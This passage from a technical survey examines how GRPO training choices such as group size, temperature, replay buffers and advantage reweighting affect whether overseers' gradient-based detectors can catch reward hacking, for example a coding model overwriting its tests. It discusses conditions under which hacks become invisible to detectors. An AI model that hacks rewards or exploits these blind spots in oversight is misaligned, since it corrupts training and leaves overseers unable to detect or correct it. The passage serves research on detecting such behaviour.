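Large groups can also reveal contrasts unrelated to reward. If 1% of answers are honest and the rest are hacks, 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one honest answer, compared with 8% of groups of eight. An overseer can then compare honest and dishonest answers to the same problem, so the topic can't explain any difference between them. If all the answers in a group pass, the advantages are still zero, so only score gradients and activations can show the contrast.

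*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) varies the number of answers sampled per prompt. It criticises DAPO's fixed group size because the trainer tends to discard very easy and very hard prompts, which biases training towards a narrow range of medium difficulty. An adaptive budget suits oversight better in this respect, because the trainer can keep a prompt on which a hack nearly always works. If the hack never fails, no amount of sampling will produce a difference in reward.

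Raising the sampling temperature is another way to get more varied answers. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* adjusts the temperature based on each prompt's history. Suppose success depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model picks the successful one 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1.2 this falls to 97.9%, which doubles the share of mixed groups of eight to 16%. An overseer could also raise the temperature to collect honest answers, though they would be less typical of the model at its normal setting.

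Other methods reduce the budget by removing answers that seem redundant. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) prunes rollouts with near-zero advantages and rollouts with equal advantages. But rollouts with equal advantages can behave differently. In the earlier group of eight with two passes, the honest solution and the hack both had an advantage of +1.73. A detector that runs after this pruning may receive only one of them.

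Sampling more answers can also help a model to discover hacks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model really solves a problem and $\epsilon$ the chance that a wrong answer passes. If every right answer also passes, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\epsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

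With $\epsilon$ at 1%, false passes make up 1% of all passes on problems the model solves half the time, and 50% on problems it solves 1% of the time. Sampling more answers doesn't change this share, but it makes rare false passes more likely to enter the training data. On a problem the model cannot solve, a group of eight contains a false pass 8% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 47% of the time. If it is the only pass in the group, its advantage is +2.65 in the smaller group and +7.94 in the larger one.

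*Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports some contrary evidence. With groups of four, the held-out reward of two models improved more slowly than their training reward, and larger groups narrowed the gap. The paper treats such a gap as a sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting could also produce it.

### Replaying prompts and answers

GRPO normally discards its rollouts after each round. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) instead stores individual rollouts with large advantages, positive or negative, and trains on them again.

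When rewards are 0 or 1, the answers with the less common reward in a group have the largest advantages in magnitude. Early in training, the buffer would therefore fill with answers that were the only pass in their group, which might include the first successful hacks. Once hacking is common, it would fill with lone failures, which might be honest attempts. Replaying these answers would reinforce hacking at first and later penalize attempts that don't hack.

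The model has changed since it wrote these answers, so their gradients are off-policy. PPO's clipping takes effect when the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the token that starts a hack had a probability of 0.1 when the trainer stored the answer and has a probability of 0.99 now. The ratio is 9.9, which is above the limit, and the advantage is positive, so the gradient for that token is exactly zero. Once the model has learned a hack, a replayed example therefore stops contributing at the token that starts it, although other tokens in the answer may still contribute.

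Without clipping, the replayed hack could have a large influence score at a time when new hacks score near zero. The score would correctly measure the hack's effect on the current update. But it would be little evidence of what the model does now, because the answer was written at an earlier stage and its advantage was calculated against that stage's failures. An overseer should at least record the age of each rollout next to its score.

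Storing prompts instead of answers avoids this problem. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep a buffer of prompts on which fewer than half of the model's answers succeed. The model writes new answers each time a prompt comes back, and the prompt leaves the buffer when its success rate reaches one half. Adding this buffer to GRPO raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's average score on 16 vision-language benchmarks from 43.8% to 45.5%. A two-billion-parameter model gained half a percentage point.

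The gradients from such a buffer are up to date, but the selection works against an overseer because a prompt leaves as soon as the model finds a hack that succeeds half the time. The prompts that remain are ones where neither honest work nor hacking has succeeded that often yet.

### Advantages for groups that agree

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, any new signal has to come from outside that group's rewards. COPO, the method that Han and colleagues propose, takes it from the other prompts in the batch. It gives every answer to prompt $q$ the same global advantage,

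$$A_q = \frac{\bar{R}_q - \text{mean}(\bar{R}_1, \dots, \bar{R}_B)}{\text{std}(\bar{R}_1, \dots, \bar{R}_B)},$$

where $\bar{R}_q$ is the average reward for that prompt and $B$ is the number of prompts. COPO blends this with the usual GRPO advantage and relies more on the global one when the final answers in a group agree. At its best, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.8% to 60.4% for a three-billion-parameter model and from 63.6% to 65.8% for a seven-billion-parameter model.

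This signal can also saturate. If a hack succeeds on every problem, all the averages are 1 and the global advantages are zero. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the differences between prompts are mostly luck. With groups of eight, each answer in an all-pass group would get a global advantage of about +0.28, while every answer in a group with one failure, including the seven successful hacks, would get about −3.3.

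Sharing one advantage also does little to favour one answer over another. Suppose the policy hacks five times out of eight on average, and honest answers pass too. A group with six hacks pushes the policy towards hacking, and a group with four pushes it away. These pushes average to zero because score gradients average to zero under the policy. The share of hacks therefore drifts at random, and more slowly as either behaviour becomes nearly universal, so the policy can stay near either extreme for a long time. A detector would find a gradient for every answer, but it would only be the score gradient multiplied by a number that depends on other prompts, so the detector could use the score gradient directly.

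RL-ZVP, from Le and colleagues, uses the model's uncertainty to set each token's advantage when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. If all are correct, the token at position $t$ gets the advantage $\alpha H_t$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $\alpha$ is a constant. If all are wrong, it gets $-\alpha(\max_k H_k - H_t)$, which penalises confident tokens most. With the same number of rollouts, average accuracy on the six benchmarks was higher than GRPO's by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 points for the larger one. RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling on most benchmarks, even when dynamic sampling used several times as many rollouts. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes shaping advantages by correctness instead of entropy alone.

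For the coding model, RL-ZVP would still provide some gradient after most groups had become uniform. The entropy at a position depends only on the text before the token, so it acts like a baseline and has no effect on average over all the answers the policy could write. But among uniform groups, RL-ZVP gives positive advantages only to those in which every answer passed. That favours passing answers over failing ones, and therefore hacks over honest failures, in groups that GRPO would ignore.

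Weighting tokens by entropy would also make the gradient harder to interpret. In the earlier example, an answer had one hack token with probability 0.99 and 20 variable-name tokens with probability 0.5, and the cosine between its score gradient and the hack's direction was 0.0045. If each choice is between two tokens, the entropy is 0.056 for the hack token and 0.69 for each variable name. Weighting by entropy therefore reduces the cosine to about 0.0004. Every answer has a gradient again, but the hack accounts for an even smaller share of it.

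A control experiment in *Prism-GRPO* (2026) is an extreme case of this. The method trains robot-control models and scores the quality of attempts that had the same outcome, so that their rewards differ. The control replaces those scores with random numbers. Almost every group then has varying rewards and passes the dynamic-sampling filter, although the added variation contains no information. After such a change, an overseer could not conclude from a fall in the share of zero-variance groups that the gradients had become informative.

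Other signals reflect the wrong objective. *LightningRL* (2026) trains language models that can write several tokens at once, and rewards both accuracy and speed. When every answer in a group is wrong, only speed distinguishes them, which often leads to reward hacking. *LightningRL* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Han and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a model rewarded for formatting learns the format and neglects the reasoning. A gradient detector could identify what such a model is learning, but would miss it if the detector's target were built for the original task.

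On prompts where every attempt fails, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised training on a teacher model's correct answers. This is equivalent to giving each token of the teacher's answer an advantage of 1. The added gradient is useful for learning, but it comes from the teacher's text and contains no information about the model's own answers.

### Reweighting groups that still differ

FADE, from Decugis and colleagues, changes the size of nonzero advantages. For an answer with reward $r_i$ in a group with average reward $\bar{r}$, the advantage is

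$$A_i = (1-\bar{r})^{\alpha-1} \times \begin{cases} r_i-\bar{r} & \text{if } r_i \ge \bar{r},\\ (r_i-\bar{r})/\delta & \text{if } r_i < \bar{r}. \end{cases}$$

The exponent uses $\alpha = (1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is a running average of the success rate. This puts the most weight on problems whose success rate is close to the current average. When the policy's entropy drops below a target, the divisor $\delta$ falls from 1 to as low as 0.3. The smaller divisor gives failures more weight and raises the entropy again.

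On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with FADE solved 40.7% of the problems in a single attempt and 68.2% within 100 attempts. With Dr. GRPO, the figures were 37.4% and 62.5%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt scores were 63.1% with FADE and 62.0% with Dr. GRPO, a difference within the reported error.

In a group where all rewards agree, $r_i - \bar{r}$ is zero, so FADE cannot restore coverage, though it can restore size. At an average success rate of 99%, $\alpha$ is about 0.01, and the first factor multiplies the advantages in a group with seven passes and one failure by 7.8. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.98, compared with 0.125 in Dr. GRPO. The failure has an advantage of −6.9 instead of −0.875, or −23 if entropy has fallen enough to bring $\delta$ to 0.3.

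Decugis and colleagues intend this shift. They reason that problems still unsolved late in training are often noisy or too hard, so the model should exploit what it already knows. For a model that has learned to overwrite its tests, that means hacking more reliably. The larger gradients would make the hack easier to detect in the few mixed groups, but would also reinforce it.

Putting more weight on hard problems has a different risk. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantage of correct answers that are rare in their group, but the calculation for imperfect graders above implies that passes on very hard problems are the most likely to be false. Amplification would raise a detector's reading for a new hack while the hack was still rare, which is the best time to catch it. But if nobody acted on the reading, the hack would spread faster.

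Some weighting methods aim to reduce reward hacking instead. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways to estimate how reliable its reward is, then shrinks the advantages in unreliable groups. In one of its tests, this stopped a runaway rise in an exploitable reward. Like Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification, it changes the gradient based on how suspect an answer looks. If the suspicion is correct, the final advantage-weighted gradient will contain less evidence of the hack, so an overseer whose detector reads that gradient should also log the reliability estimate.

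### Choosing problems by gradient direction

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a test of detectors alongside these fixes, but it treats gradient comparison and difficulty filtering as competing methods. It computes a GRPO gradient for each candidate problem and measures that gradient's cosine similarity to the average gradient from a small set of trusted validation problems. It then trains on the candidates with the highest similarity and repeats the selection as the policy changes. In tests with unreliable rewards, unbalanced data and data of little use, the method outperformed the baselines, which included filtering by accuracy.

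This suggests that a gradient's direction can provide information that the success rate does not. A difficulty filter treats a problem with a 50% success rate as ideal even if every success is a hack. If the validation problems have no loophole, that problem's gradient may point away from the target.

The experiments do not show whether the comparison would still work for a policy that hacks almost every time. Yang, Du and colleagues use 16 answers to score each candidate in their standard setting. If the hack succeeded 99% of the time, all 16 answers would pass on 85% of the problems, and those problems would provide no gradient to compare. The validation target might remain usable, because a hack that fails on the trusted problems would leave their rewards mixed. Dynamic sampling would find candidates that have usable gradients, but these would again come disproportionately from problems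 where the hack sometimes fails.
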